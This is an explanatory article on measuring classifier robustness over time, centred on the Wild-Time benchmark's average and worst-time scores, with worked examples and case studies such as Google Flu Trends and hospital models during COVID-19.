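# Average and worst-time accuracy on future data as measures of a model's robustness over time

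## What does it mean to test a model on the future?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. For example, it might label e-mails as spam or not spam, or headlines by newspaper section. Developers fit the program, called the model, to one set of examples (the training data), then count its mistakes on another (the test data). The most common measure is accuracy, the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. A spam filter that sorts 940 of 1,000 test e-mails correctly has an accuracy of 94%.

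Accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. If 3% of patients die in hospital, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 97% accurate. The usual substitute is ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case (a patient who died) a higher risk score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

Developers want such scores mainly to learn how a model will do in use, when the data will be newer than anything in the training set. A model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches worked remarkably well in 2008, but five years later its estimates were double the true level. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) cites this case among its reasons for testing models on data from after the training period. It is a benchmark, a public collection of datasets with fixed rules for comparing methods. It summarizes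 a model's results on those later data by the average accuracy over all later periods and the accuracy in the worst one.

### Why a random test sample flatters a model

The standard way to get test data is to shuffle all the examples and set a random share aside. Testing on that share shows whether a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not how well it will do on later data, because the shuffle spreads examples from every week and year across both the training and test sets.

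The effect is easiest to see in data that change slowly from one record to the next. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) studies a Canadian Coast Guard ship whose instruments record once a second. If a random 80% of the readings are used for training, the chance that they include at least one of a test reading's two immediate neighbours is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. A model can then score well by interpolating between readings it has already fitted, which doesn't help it predict fuel consumption on next month's voyage. Repeating the random split would not have revealed the problem, because ten random splits gave almost the same result (the test error had a standard deviation below 0.08 litres per hour for every model). Splitting by date instead reversed the ranking of the two families of models.

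To test a model on future data, the evaluator splits the data by date instead of at random, training on everything before a chosen date and testing on what comes after. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), an earlier study of software that moderates reader comments, isolates the effect of date by using two training sets and a single evaluation set. One training set comes from the same period as the evaluation comments, as in a random split, and the other comes from an earlier period. Neither contains any of the evaluation comments. Since the training sets differ only in their dates, any difference in score comes from those dates, for instance because the earlier set lacks names and slang that readers had not yet started using.

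Models can score much lower when the test data comes from a later period than when it is chosen at random. *SEROA* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested three published classifiers that infer the type of service behind encrypted internet traffic, using about eleven months of traffic. On a random 70:30 split, all three scored above 90% on macro-F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases for each class and averages the results across classes. When trained on traffic from before 6 May 2021 and tested on the rest, all three scored roughly 75%. In each of five service classes, the features of the training and test data also differed more under the split by date than under the random one, which makes it hard to attribute the drop to chance.

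Elsewhere the difference is smaller and less consistent. In *Aeolus* (2025), a dataset for predicting flight delays, the ROC-AUC of seven models was on average 0.057 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) under random splitting than under splitting by date. But one of the models, SAINT, had higher accuracy on the split by date (77.2% against 72.8%), even though its ROC-AUC was lower there.

*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) found that the amount by which a random split overstates future performance depends heavily on which days are used. The models predicted whether a user would click, using ten days of advertising logs. For a model trained on the first five days, a random split overstated the ROC-AUC on the nearest test day by about 0.014. When the five-day training window moved forward by one day, the difference on the nearest test day fell to within 0.001 of zero,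 but it was 0.009 to 0.019 on later days. Part of the 0.014 may reflect training set size, since the random split had 20% more rows to train on. Even so, no standard discount would turn a random-split score into an estimate of future performance. Estimating it requires testing on later data, preferably from more than one starting date.

Testing on future data can also change how models rank. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of data in table form, showed that model types ranked differently on random and time-based splits. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, had a smaller lead on the time-based splits. Scores on those splits also varied more between training runs, so a test on future data tends to be noisier as well as harsher.

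A split by date can mislead if the evaluator sorts by the wrong date. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) used only trials that had ended, and the original plan was to sort them by start date. But among trials that began late in the study period, only the short ones had ended in time to enter the dataset, so the test set would have filled up with short and mostly small trials. The researchers sorted by completion date instead. Under the original plan, a drop in the score might have looked like a change in medicine when it came from how the data were collected.

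### What changes, and in what pattern

A period is the unit of time over which an evaluator calculates one accuracy, such as a month or a year. Wild-Time calls this a "timestamp". In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same periods as the training data. Wild-Time holds out a random 10% of the data from each training period, or 20% for its hospital data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy here means accuracy on data from periods later than the training data. In other fields, the term also covers data from a different hospital or country.

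High ID accuracy doesn't guarantee high OOD accuracy. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained image classifiers on American high-school portraits, moving the training cut-off forward through the decades. Their larger convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local patches, reached about 93% accuracy on held-out portraits from the latest training period and about 79% on portraits from later years. A much simpler network, with no built-in information about which pixels are near each other, fell about half as much, from 69% to near 62%. It was still the least accurate of these networks on future portraits, which is a reason to look at the level of OOD accuracy as well as the size of the drop. Some of the drop may also occur because later data is harder for any model to classify, as Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) point out in *Tracking Adaptation Time*.

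Temporal shift causes the fall in accuracy. P_t(x, y) denotes the joint distribution of inputs x and their labels y in period t. Temporal shift occurs when this distribution in later periods differs from the one in the training periods. The distribution need not change from each period to the next. Holzinger and Colletti distinguish three ways it can change.

The inputs can change while the rule that links them to labels stays the same. This is covariate shift, a change in P(x) alone. For example, when a shop's customers buy better phones, the photographs of receipts they send in become sharper, but the correct label for an 8 is still 8.

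The frequency of the labels, P(y), can change, which is called label shift. In winter, for example, a larger share of patients with a cough have flu. A model trained on summer patients will diagnose flu too rarely in winter.

The relation between input and label, P(y | x), can also change, which researchers call concept drift. A salary that counted as high in 1990 may count as modest today. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the phrase "neural network attack" used to appear mostly in computer security papers and gradually became more common in machine learning, so the best guess about the field of a paper with that phrase in its title changed as well.

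Real data usually mix these kinds of change. A new fashion in portraits changes the inputs, and if long hair becomes common among boys, it also changes what long hair indicates. Yao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their work does not separate covariate shift from concept drift, so one cannot tell from a low score on their benchmark alone which kind of change caused it.

Changes also follow different patterns over time. A trend is a lasting drift in one direction, such as the slow spread of smiling in school portraits. A season is a pattern that repeats each cycle, such as the winter rise in flu. A shock is a sudden change, such as a hospital replacing its diagnosis codes overnight or a pandemic emptying airports. Any of the three kinds of shift can follow any of these patterns. The pattern matters for testing because several years of training data will normally contain every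 season but may contain nothing like the next shock.

### The six tasks of Wild-Time

Wild-Time consists of five datasets with six prediction tasks. In its main procedure, the fixed-split test (Eval-Fix), researchers train a model once on all data from before a split date and test it on every later period.

| Task | Input | What the model predicts | Length of a period | Test periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
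| Yearbook | Portrait from a US high-school yearbook | Gender, recorded as male or female | 1 year | 43 (1971–2013) |
| FMoW-Time | Satellite image | Type of land use (62 categories) | 1 year | 5 (2013–2017) |
| MIMIC-Readmission | Diagnosis and treatment codes of a hospital stay | Readmission within 15 days | 3 years | 2 (2014–2016, 2017–2019) |
| MIMIC-Mortality | Diagnosis and treatment codes of a hospital stay | Death in hospital | 3 years | 2 (2014–2016, 2017–2019) |
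| HuffPost | News headline | News category (11 categories) | 1 year | 3 (2016–2018) |
| arXiv | Title of a research paper | Main subject category (172 categories) | 1 year | 6 (2017–2022) |

The hospital periods are three years long because the records give the year of admission only within a three-year range, to protect patients. Five of the six tasks use accuracy, but MIMIC-Mortality uses ROC-AUC because deaths are rare.

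Yao and colleagues say the FMoW-Time test set covers two years in one passage and four in another, but the image counts in their appendix add up only for the five years from 2013 to 2017. The published results also differ. For ordinary training, average accuracy over the test years is 54.07% in the paper but 51.99% on the leaderboard of the project's website, Wild-Time's *A benchmark for in-the-wild distribution shift over time*. Anyone comparing a new method with the old ones on this task should check which version of the figures they are using.

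Ordinary training here means empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which fits a model by minimising its average loss on the training data and ignores dates. In the 2022 results, ERM performed worse on OOD data than on ID data in all six tasks. The drop ranged from 4.0 percentage points on FMoW-Time (58.1% to 54.1%) to 18.5 on Yearbook (98.0% to 79.5%), with drops of 9.0 points on HuffPost and 7.8 on arXiv. Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% in their abstract, but the six drops for ERM average 11.5 points. More elaborate methods did not consistently do better than ERM.

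These losses partly reflect how the datasets were chosen. Yao and colleagues state that they included a dataset only if it met three conditions: the shift occurred naturally, in real data with dates attached; performance fell substantially between the training and test periods; and the fall was gradual from one period to the next.

The requirement that accuracy fall substantially limits the conclusions most. A set of tasks chosen because accuracy falls over time cannot show how often such falls occur. Yao and colleagues rejected a weather dataset on which they saw no clear effect of time. They also chose split dates that produced large falls. For each dataset, they tried divisions from 40% training and 60% test periods up to 80% and 20%, ran ERM on each, and kept the one with the largest gap between ID and OOD accuracy. That is a sensible way to build a hard test for new methods, but it makes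 the gaps larger than a typical split date would have.

Requiring gradual change tends to exclude datasets with sudden shifts. Yao and colleagues excluded a dataset on how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target proteins because performance on it collapsed abruptly in 2017, but they concede that some sudden shifts remain in the tasks they kept. A smaller restriction is that they kept only the HuffPost news categories that occur in every year. A model on that task therefore never has to handle a category that didn't exist when it was trained, although real news classifiers sometimes do.

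The fixed-split test gives each model one score per test period, so a hospital model gets two scores and a Yearbook model gets 43. If one Yearbook model is ahead of another in 30 of those 43 years and far behind in the other 13, the scores alone don't determine which model is better. Ranking thirteen training methods, as Wild-Time does, requires a rule for reducing each model's scores to one or two numbers.

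## How are the average and worst-time scores calculated?

Yao and colleagues write R_t for a model's score in test period t of the fixed-split test, and they reduce these scores to two numbers:

Average = (1/n) × Σ R_t

Worst = min R_t

Here n is the number of test periods, and the sum and minimum are taken over all n. Yao and colleagues use the average to measure overall performance on later data and the worst-time score to measure robustness over time. The average-worst gap is the average minus the worst-time score, and it is zero only if the model scores the same in every period. For a measure where lower is better, such as an error in litres per hour, the worst score is the maximum instead.

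To illustrate the formulas, suppose a company trains three models on the same past data and tests each on data from the next eight quarters.

| Model | Accuracy in quarters 1 to 8 (%) | Average | Worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88, 88, 88, 88, 88, 88, 88, 88 | 88 | 88 | 0 |
| B | 94, 94, 94, 74, 94, 94, 94, 74 | 89 | 74 | 15 |
| C | 96, 94, 92, 90, 88, 86, 84, 82 | 89 | 82 | 7 |

Model A's accuracy is steady, B's drops sharply in every fourth quarter, and C's falls 2 points a quarter. B and C tie for the highest average accuracy at 89, and A averages 88. A has the highest worst-time accuracy at 88, followed by C at 82 and B at 74. Neither formula depends on the order of the periods. If C improved from 82 to 96 instead of falling from 96 to 82, its average accuracy would still be 89 and its worst-time accuracy would still be 82.

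The average and worst-time scores leave out more detail when there are more test periods. With two periods, as in the hospital tasks, they leave out only which period was worse, because the better period's score is twice the average minus the worst. With 43 test years, as in Yearbook, a model with an average of 80% and a worst year of 63% might have one year at 63% and the rest near 80%, or twenty years at 63% and the rest near 95%.

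### Results for ordinary training

ERM's scores on the six tasks illustrate the size of the gap in practice. Each score below is the mean of three training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The runs used different random seeds, which are numbers that fix random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The scores come from the full results in Yao and colleagues' appendix, and the gaps are calculated by subtraction.

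| Task | ID score | Average | Worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 (1.40) | 79.50 (6.23) | 63.09 (5.15) | 16.41 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 (0.15) | 54.07 (0.25) | 46.00 (0.79) | 8.07 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 73.00 (2.94) | 61.33 (3.45) | 59.46 (3.66) | 1.87 |
| MIMIC-Mortality (ROC-AUC) | 90.89 (0.59) | 72.89 (8.96) | 65.80 (12.3) | 7.09 |
| HuffPost | 79.40 (0.05) | 70.42 (1.15) | 68.71 (1.36) | 1.71 |
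| arXiv | 53.78 (0.16) | 45.94 (0.97) | 44.09 (1.05) | 1.85 |

On HuffPost, arXiv and MIMIC-Readmission, nearly all of the drop in accuracy is between the ID score and the average, so the worst-time score adds little. On HuffPost, ERM falls 9.0 points from the ID score to the average and only another 1.7 from the average to the worst year. On FMoW-Time, most of the drop is instead between the average and the worst-time score, with ERM falling 4.0 points from the ID score to the average and another 8.1 to the worst-time score. If we looked only at the average, ERM would seem to hold up best on FMoW-Time.

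Some of these figures are uncertain because their standard deviations are large. On MIMIC-Mortality, ERM's worst-time score is 65.80 with a standard deviation of 12.3, and guessing would score 50. Three runs are too few to tell how far above guessing ERM usually scores in its worse block of years.

The ID score is also an average over periods, but it uses less data. It uses only the held-out share of each training period, while the other two scores use every example from the test periods. On Yearbook, the ID score uses 1,677 portraits from 41 training years, or about 41 a year, and the other two use 21,439 portraits from 43 test years, or about 500 a year.

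One table in the appendix lists different Yearbook scores for ERM, 81.98 and 69.62. This is probably a copying error, because the main results give those scores for fine-tuning, another training method.

### The stream test

The fixed-split test suits a model that nobody updates. Many developers update their models, and the stream test imitates this. The evaluator trains the model on the first period, tests it on the next K periods, updates it with data from the second period, tests it on the K periods after that, and so on. R_{i,j} is the score in period j of the model trained on data through period i.

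Suppose K = 2 and there are two versions:

| Version | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained up to period 1 | 90 | 80 | not tested |
| Trained up to period 2 | not tested | 88 | 86 |

The stream average is the mean of all four scores, (90 + 80 + 88 + 86) / 4 = 86. The stream worst is the mean of the two versions' lower scores, (80 + 86) / 2 = 83. It is higher than the lowest single score in the table, 80, because it averages the worst score from each version's own test window.

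With V for the number of versions, the formulas are:

Stream average = (1/(V × K)) × Σ_i Σ_j R_{i,j}

Stream worst = (1/V) × Σ_i min_j R_{i,j}

In both scores, i runs over the versions and j runs from i + 1 to i + K. Yao and colleagues let i run over all T periods, but the last K versions don't have K later periods to be tested on. The diagram in their appendix stops at version T − K, so V should be T − K.

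Averaging the minima reduces the effect of a single bad period. Yearbook covers 84 years, so K = 10 gives 74 versions. Suppose every version scores 90% in every year except one in the middle, when every version scores 60%. That year falls in the test windows of ten versions, so the stream worst is (10 × 60 + 64 × 90) / 74, or 85.9%, and the stream average is 89.6%. In a fixed-split test that included the bad year, the worst-time score would be 60%. Stream and fixed-split worst-time scores are therefore not directly comparable.

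The stream average also weights periods unequally. In the small example, period 3 counts twice because both versions are tested on it, while periods 2 and 4 count once each. On HuffPost, with seven years of data and K = 3, four versions produce twelve scores. The years 2015 and 2016 account for three scores each, together half of the total, while 2013 and 2018 account for one each.

Yao and colleagues set K to ten years for Yearbook, six for FMoW-Time and arXiv, and three for HuffPost. For the hospital tasks, K is a single three-year block, so the average and minimum are the same and they report only the average. They publish their stream results as curves, with one point for each version, and don't give the two overall stream scores as numbers. Wild-Time's online leaderboard also uses only the fixed-split test, which helps explain why most comparisons use that test.

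The early versions in a stream test have trained on very little data: after its first year, an FMoW-Time model has trained on 1,455 images, compared with 76,863 for the fixed-split model. A low score for an early version may therefore come from a shortage of examples rather than a change in the images, and the stream average mixes the two effects.

Yao and colleagues point out that the fixed-split test can be seen as one step of the stream test, with a single version and K equal to the number of remaining periods. The formulas match, but the two tests train their models differently. In the fixed-split test, a Yearbook model gets 3,000 training updates on portraits drawn from all the training years together. In the stream test, it gets 100 updates on each year in turn, so it always learns from the most recent portraits last. A stream version that has reached 1970 is therefore still a different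 model from the one the fixed-split test evaluates.

### Older scores behind the pair

Yao and colleagues take the table of versions and periods from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's (2017) work on continual learning, the study of models that learn tasks in sequence. Researchers in that field mostly want to know whether a model forgets old tasks as it learns new ones, so they look at the cells where a newer version is tested on an older task. The stream test uses only the cells where a version is tested on data from later periods. Yao and colleagues also extend the evaluation from just the next period to the next K periods.

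The minimum comes from worst-group scores. An evaluator divides the test data into groups, such as hospitals or regions of the world, and reports the score in the group where the model does worst. An earlier benchmark scored satellite-image models this way by region. Some training methods have the same aim. GroupDRO, for example, minimises the loss in the worst group of the training data, and Yao and colleagues adapted it to time by treating windows of consecutive periods as the groups.

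The groups that GroupDRO works on are present in the training data, so a developer can find the weak one and collect more examples from it. This isn't possible when time periods replace groups, because the worst test period is still in the future when training ends, and nobody knows yet which period it will be.

### Equal weight for periods or for examples

In the fixed-split average, every period counts the same, however many examples it holds. The alternative is to pool all the test examples and count each of them once. For accuracy, pooling gives an average of the period scores weighted by the number of examples. On FMoW-Time the two rules differ a good deal, because each test year has a weight of 20% under one and the following weights under the other:

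| Test year | Images | Weight if every image counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,850 | 9% |
| 2014 | 6,192 | 15% |
| 2015 | 9,873 | 23% |
| 2016 | 15,959 | 38% |
| 2017 | 6,149 | 15% |

A model might score 60% in four of these years and 50% in the fifth. With equal weight per year, its average is 58.0% whichever year is the bad one. With equal weight per image, its average is 56.2% if the bad year is 2016 and 59.1% if it is 2013. The worst-time score is 50% in every case, because the minimum doesn't depend on how many images each period contains.

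HuffPost's test headlines are also spread unevenly across years, with 48% from 2016, the first test year, and 16% from 2018. Yao and colleagues found that models did best on this task in the earliest test year, so counting each headline equally would probably raise the averages.

Weighting each period equally is reasonable for a benchmark about time, because the number of images from a given year mostly reflects how the researchers gathered the data. Without equal weights, 2016 would dominate the FMoW-Time average. The drawback is that a small period counts as much as a large one, even though its score is less precise.

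Pooling also changes which patients ROC-AUC compares. A score calculated within a three-year block compares patients who died only with survivors from the same block, while a pooled score also compares patients from 2014–2016 with patients from 2017–2019. A model that ranks patients well within each block but gives everyone in the later block a higher risk would therefore have a good average over the two blocks but a lower pooled score. The average would not reveal this problem, which a hospital would notice if it used one fixed risk threshold for years.

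### The length of a period

The worst-time score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides time. Merging two periods replaces their scores with a single score between them, so it can only raise the minimum or leave it unchanged.

Model B shows how much the worst score can rise when accuracy is measured over longer periods. These figures assume that every quarter has the same number of examples. B's worst score is 74% by quarter and 84% by half-year, when its scores are 94%, 84%, 94% and 84%. By calendar year, both scores are 89%, so B looks as steady as A and one point better. B's average is 89% in all three cases. Model C's worst score rises only from 82% by quarter to 83% by half-year and 85% by year, because its neighbouring quarters have similar scores.

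All six tasks use periods of at least a year. A news classifier that failed every December could therefore get a good worst-time score on HuffPost, and the three-year hospital blocks would average a bad year with two others. Shorter periods would reveal such failures, but their scores would be noisier because each period would contain fewer examples.

### Averaging over training runs

With several training runs, the worst-time score can depend on whether the evaluator averages the runs before or after taking the minimum over test periods. Suppose one run scores 80 in the first period and 70 in the second, and another scores 70 and then 80. Taking each run's minimum and then averaging gives 70. Averaging the runs first gives 75 in both periods, so the minimum is 75.

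Taking each run's minimum before averaging across runs never gives a higher worst-time score than averaging first, because a run's minimum is at most equal to its score in any period. The two orders give the same result when all the runs do worst in the same period. The order doesn't affect the average score, so any difference in the worst-time score changes the average-worst gap by the same amount.

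The minimum within each run is more useful to a company that will deploy one trained model, because its users will experience that model's worst period even if other runs were more accurate in that period.

Yao and colleagues don't say in their paper whether they found each run's minimum and then averaged those minimums, or averaged the runs first and then found the worst period. The instructions for their software have the user set one random seed for each run, and their tables give a standard deviation for the worst-time score. Both facts suggest that they found each run's minimum first, but they could also have averaged the runs first and reported the spread of the runs in the worst period. Anyone adding a new method to the comparison should confirm the order in the evaluation code, particularly for Yearbook, which has many years, so different runs could do worst in different ones.

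### The split date and the end of the test

Both scores depend on when the test starts and ends. If the company had tested its models for only three quarters, B would have scored 94 on average and 94 at worst. Adding a fourth quarter lowers those scores to 89 and 74. C scores 93 and 90 over four quarters, and 89 and 82 over eight. Extending a test can lower a model's worst-time score but never raise it, so a worst-time score over 43 Yearbook years is not directly comparable with one over two hospital blocks.

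Moving the split date also changes the model. With an earlier date, the model trains on fewer periods, has to predict further ahead, and is tested on more periods, so a bad one is more likely to turn up. Because Yao and colleagues kept the date with the largest ID-OOD gap, the number of candidate dates matters too. If every period boundary in the range they considered is a candidate, Yearbook has 34 possible split dates, FMoW-Time and arXiv have six each, HuffPost has three, and the hospital tasks have two. The largest of 34 gaps is likely to exceed a typical gap by more than the larger of two would. Choosing the date this way therefore probably inflates the Yearbook drop most, but we can't tell by how much without ERM's results on the rejected dates.

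Although the selection rule did not use the worst-time score, it affects that score indirectly, because a date that produces a low average often produces a low minimum too.

Anyone repeating the test also needs to know whether the split year belongs to the training or the test period. Yao and colleagues define it as the last training period in the paper's main text but as the first test period in the appendix. For HuffPost, where the training years are 2012–2015, the main text therefore gives 2015 as the split year and the appendix gives 2016. For arXiv, however, the appendix lists 2016 as the split year even though it is a training year. Users enter the split date in the software by hand, and misreading it by a year would leave HuffPost with two or four test years instead of three.

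The conflicting statements about FMoW-Time's test years may also explain why the results on Wild-Time's leaderboard differ from those in the paper. ERM's average is lower on the leaderboard, but its worst-time score is higher (48.79% compared with 46.00%), so the gap between the two scores is 3.2 points instead of 8.1. A later split, such as the one in the paper's text, with training up to 2015, could produce both changes. Newer training data would help in the most distant years, where models on this task do worst, and the average would no longer include the easier years from 2013 to 2015. This is only a guess, since the website doesn't explain the difference.

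## What can an average over future periods hide?

A model can average 90% accuracy over twelve months and still get about two-thirds of its predictions wrong in one of them. The lowest accuracy possible in a single period depends on the average, the number of periods and the model's best accuracy.

Let A be the average accuracy over n equally weighted periods, and let c be a ceiling that the model exceeds in none of them. The n scores add up to nA. The other n − 1 periods contribute at most (n − 1)c to that sum, so the worst period has to contribute the rest:

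Worst ≥ nA − (n − 1)c

If accuracy averages A over n periods and never exceeds c, the lowest possible accuracy in any one period is A − (n − 1)(c − A). Each of the other periods can be at most c − A above the average, and the bad period can fall below it by the sum of those surpluses. With 12 months, an average of 90% and a ceiling of 95%, eleven months can each be 5 points above the average, which allows the twelfth to be 55 points below it, at 35%. With the same average and ceiling, the lowest possible accuracy is 85% for two periods and 75% for four. For nineteen or more periods it is zero, so the average no longer guarantees a minimum accuracy above zero.

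Evaluators who publish only an average rarely give a ceiling on the score for a single period. The ID score is a rough substitute, since models usually do worse on later data. Ordinary training on Wild-Time's HuffPost task had an average of 70.4% over three years and an ID score of 79.4%, which implies a lower limit of 52.5% for the worst year. The actual worst year was 68.7%. On arXiv, with six test years, the lower limit is 6.7% and the actual worst year was 44.1%. On Yearbook, with 43 years, the formula gives a negative limit, which is uninformative. The actual scores are far above these limits partly because Yao and colleagues chose tasks on which performance falls gradually. Gradual decline spreads the loss over many periods, while a shock can put most of it into one.

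Averaging over more periods also makes a bad one harder to notice. If accuracy is g in every period except one, where it is d points lower, the average over n periods is g − d/n. If one month is at 35% and the rest are at 95%, the bad month lowers the average by 5 points over one year, 2.5 over two years and 1 over five. The five-year average is 94%, which few people would investigate. The worst-time score is 35% in all three cases.

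### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, the flu model that Yao and colleagues cite as a warning, shows how this can happen. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate the weekly share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes official figures from its surveillance network, but they arrive one to two weeks late. Google's engineers took 50 million common search queries, picked the 45 or so whose weekly counts best matched the official figures for 2003 to 2007, and fitted a linear model to them.

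In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States outside the usual flu season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared the original model's estimates with the official figures before and during the pandemic. The paper used correlation, which is 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

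| Period | Correlation | Error (percentage points of visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic, September 2003 to March 2009 | 0.906 | 0.6 |
| Whole pandemic period, March to December 2009 | 0.912 | 1.8 |
| First wave, March to August 2009 | 0.290 | 0.8 |
| Second wave, August to December 2009 | 0.916 | 2.3 |

The model's correlation over the whole pandemic period was slightly higher than before. The overall figure hides the near-failure in the first wave because illness rates varied much more in the second wave, so those weeks dominate the calculation. The error, however, triples over the pandemic period and is largest in the second wave, when far more people were ill. The worst wave therefore depends on whether the model is judged by correlation or error.

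Cook and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the original model's search volume, and people searched for them less than expected. People may also use different search terms when they catch flu in summer. The updated model that Google released in September 2009 had a correlation of 0.945 in the first wave, but Google had used data from those same weeks to build it, so that score doesn't measure accuracy on future data.

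Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, used a measure closer to what health officials need. They estimated the normal level of flu-like illness for each week, subtracted it, and added up the excess during each epidemic. The table compares the national totals with the estimates Google's model produced at the time. The last row gives the sum for the three epidemics.

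| Epidemic | Official excess | Google's excess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009 | 59.2 | 43.8 | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13 | 27.3 | 73.2 | 2.68 |
| All three | 96.8 | 117.3 | 1.21 |

Over the three epidemics together, the estimates were only 21% too high, because the overestimate in 2012–13 offset the two underestimates. (The original model produced the first estimate and the updated model the other two.) Unlike signed errors, wrong answers in different periods cannot cancel each other when accuracy is averaged, but high accuracy in some periods can still hide low accuracy in others.

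Correlation would not have revealed the 2012–13 failure either. Olson and colleagues report an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.90 for that season, even though the national estimates were far too high, showed the epidemic starting eight weeks early and peaked three weeks late. They also report an R² of 0.91 for the first wave of 2009, while Cook and colleagues' correlation of 0.290 corresponds to an R² of only 0.08. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the different dates used. Cook and colleagues started in late March but left out two weeks of intense media attention, and Olson and colleagues started in late April, when those two weeks began. Moving the boundaries of a short period by a few weeks can change its score a great deal.

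A long average can also overstate a model's accuracy on future data if it includes the training periods. Olson and colleagues found that the original model's national R² was 0.86 over all the weeks they studied, but it was 0.91 in the weeks Google had used to choose the queries and 0.64 afterwards. For New York, R² fell from 0.89 to 0.03 between the same periods.

The overestimate in 2012–13 was part of a longer run of errors. From August 2011, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 policy article, describes large errors like the one in 2012–13 as mostly avoidable, given that Google had built the model to predict the same CDC reports that showed it was wrong. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that Google recalibrated the model for the 2013–14 season. Google stopped publishing estimates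 in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on tools for tracking outbreaks.

### Clinical models during the COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 caused a similar problem for hospital models that predict outcomes for individual patients. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts, when a patient arrives at an emergency department, whether the hospital will admit them. The researchers trained it on visits from 2016 and 2017 and then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023 without retraining.

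An average over future periods can hide a decline within them. The model's ROC-AUC rose from 0.860 on the training years to an average of 0.875 over the six later years, and its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.0%. Yet performance deteriorated within the simulation, mostly between 2020 and 2022. If the 24 quarters count equally and none scored above 0.90, an average ROC-AUC of 0.875 could still include one quarter at 0.30, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Nothing suggests that the model did that badly, but the average alone can't rule it out.

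The average daily error in the predicted number of beds rose from 0.04 in the training years to 7.42 in the simulation, a problem that a hospital would also have noticed but that neither score reflects. ROC-AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, and the ranking can stay good while the predicted probabilities all drift upwards or downwards. To predict the number of beds, a hospital needs those probabilities to add up to the right total. Retraining every six months raised the average ROC-AUC to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave almost the same, 0.892. The old model's 0.875 had looked like an improvement only because it was compared with the model's score in its own training years.

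*Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) used data from after the pandemic to test models trained before it to forecast patient numbers. The percentage errors grew considerably for every shift except the night shift. An average over shifts would understate the errors of the day forecasts and overstate those of the night forecasts.

Some models scored almost as well on later data. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tested a model that predicts death in intensive care. Its ROC-AUC was 0.900 for patients from 2017–2019 and 0.896 for those from 2020–2022, although mortality rose from 13.1% in the training data to 15.1% in the later group. The score of an older type of network in the same study also changed little, from 0.894 to 0.892. The researchers had no record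 of which patients had COVID-19. The 2020–2022 scores also cover all three years, so they could hide a few months of poor performance in spring 2020.

Comparing different pairs of years can separate a sudden shock from slower change. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration, compares three pairs. The change from 2016 to 2018 covers slow drift before the pandemic, 2019 to 2020 covers the pandemic's first phase, and 2016 to 2020 covers both. Each risk score predicts outcomes in the following year, so the 2019 scores predict outcomes in 2020. From the last comparison alone, a reader could not tell whether the score had been getting worse for years or had changed suddenly.

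### Failures inside a period

Dividing the test into periods only partly solves the problem, because each period's score is itself an average. The formula for the worst month also applies within a year, so a test year averaging 90% with no month above 95% can still contain a month at 35%. The evaluator's calendar-year averages hid Model B's bad quarters in the same way.

A score for all users averages over groups in the same way. If a group makes up a share w of the test data and the model is d points less accurate on it than on everyone else, overall accuracy is w × d points below the accuracy on everyone else. For a group with 5% of the data, a 40-point deficit lowers overall accuracy by only 2 points.

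*WILDS* (2020), an earlier benchmark from which Yao and colleagues took their satellite images, shows how the effects of time and group can combine. Its researchers trained a network on images from before 2013 to recognise land use. They tested it on images of other locations, some from the same years and some from 2016 and 2017. Each figure below is the mean of three training runs, and the changes are differences between these means.

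| Region | Accuracy before 2013 (%) | Accuracy from 2016 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| All images | 59.7 | 53.0 | −6.7 |

Accuracy fell by 6.7 points on all images but by 36.8 points on images from Africa. The other regions' scores imply that about 11% of the later images came from Africa. If the model had misclassified all of these, its overall accuracy would still have been about 49%.

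A regional breakdown of accuracy on the older images wouldn't have helped predict that Africa would become the worst region, because it was then the second-best. Comparing the worst region's accuracy on the older and later images also understates Africa's decline. That accuracy fell 26.0 points, from 58.3% to 32.3%, but the first figure is for Europe or Asia and the second is for Africa.

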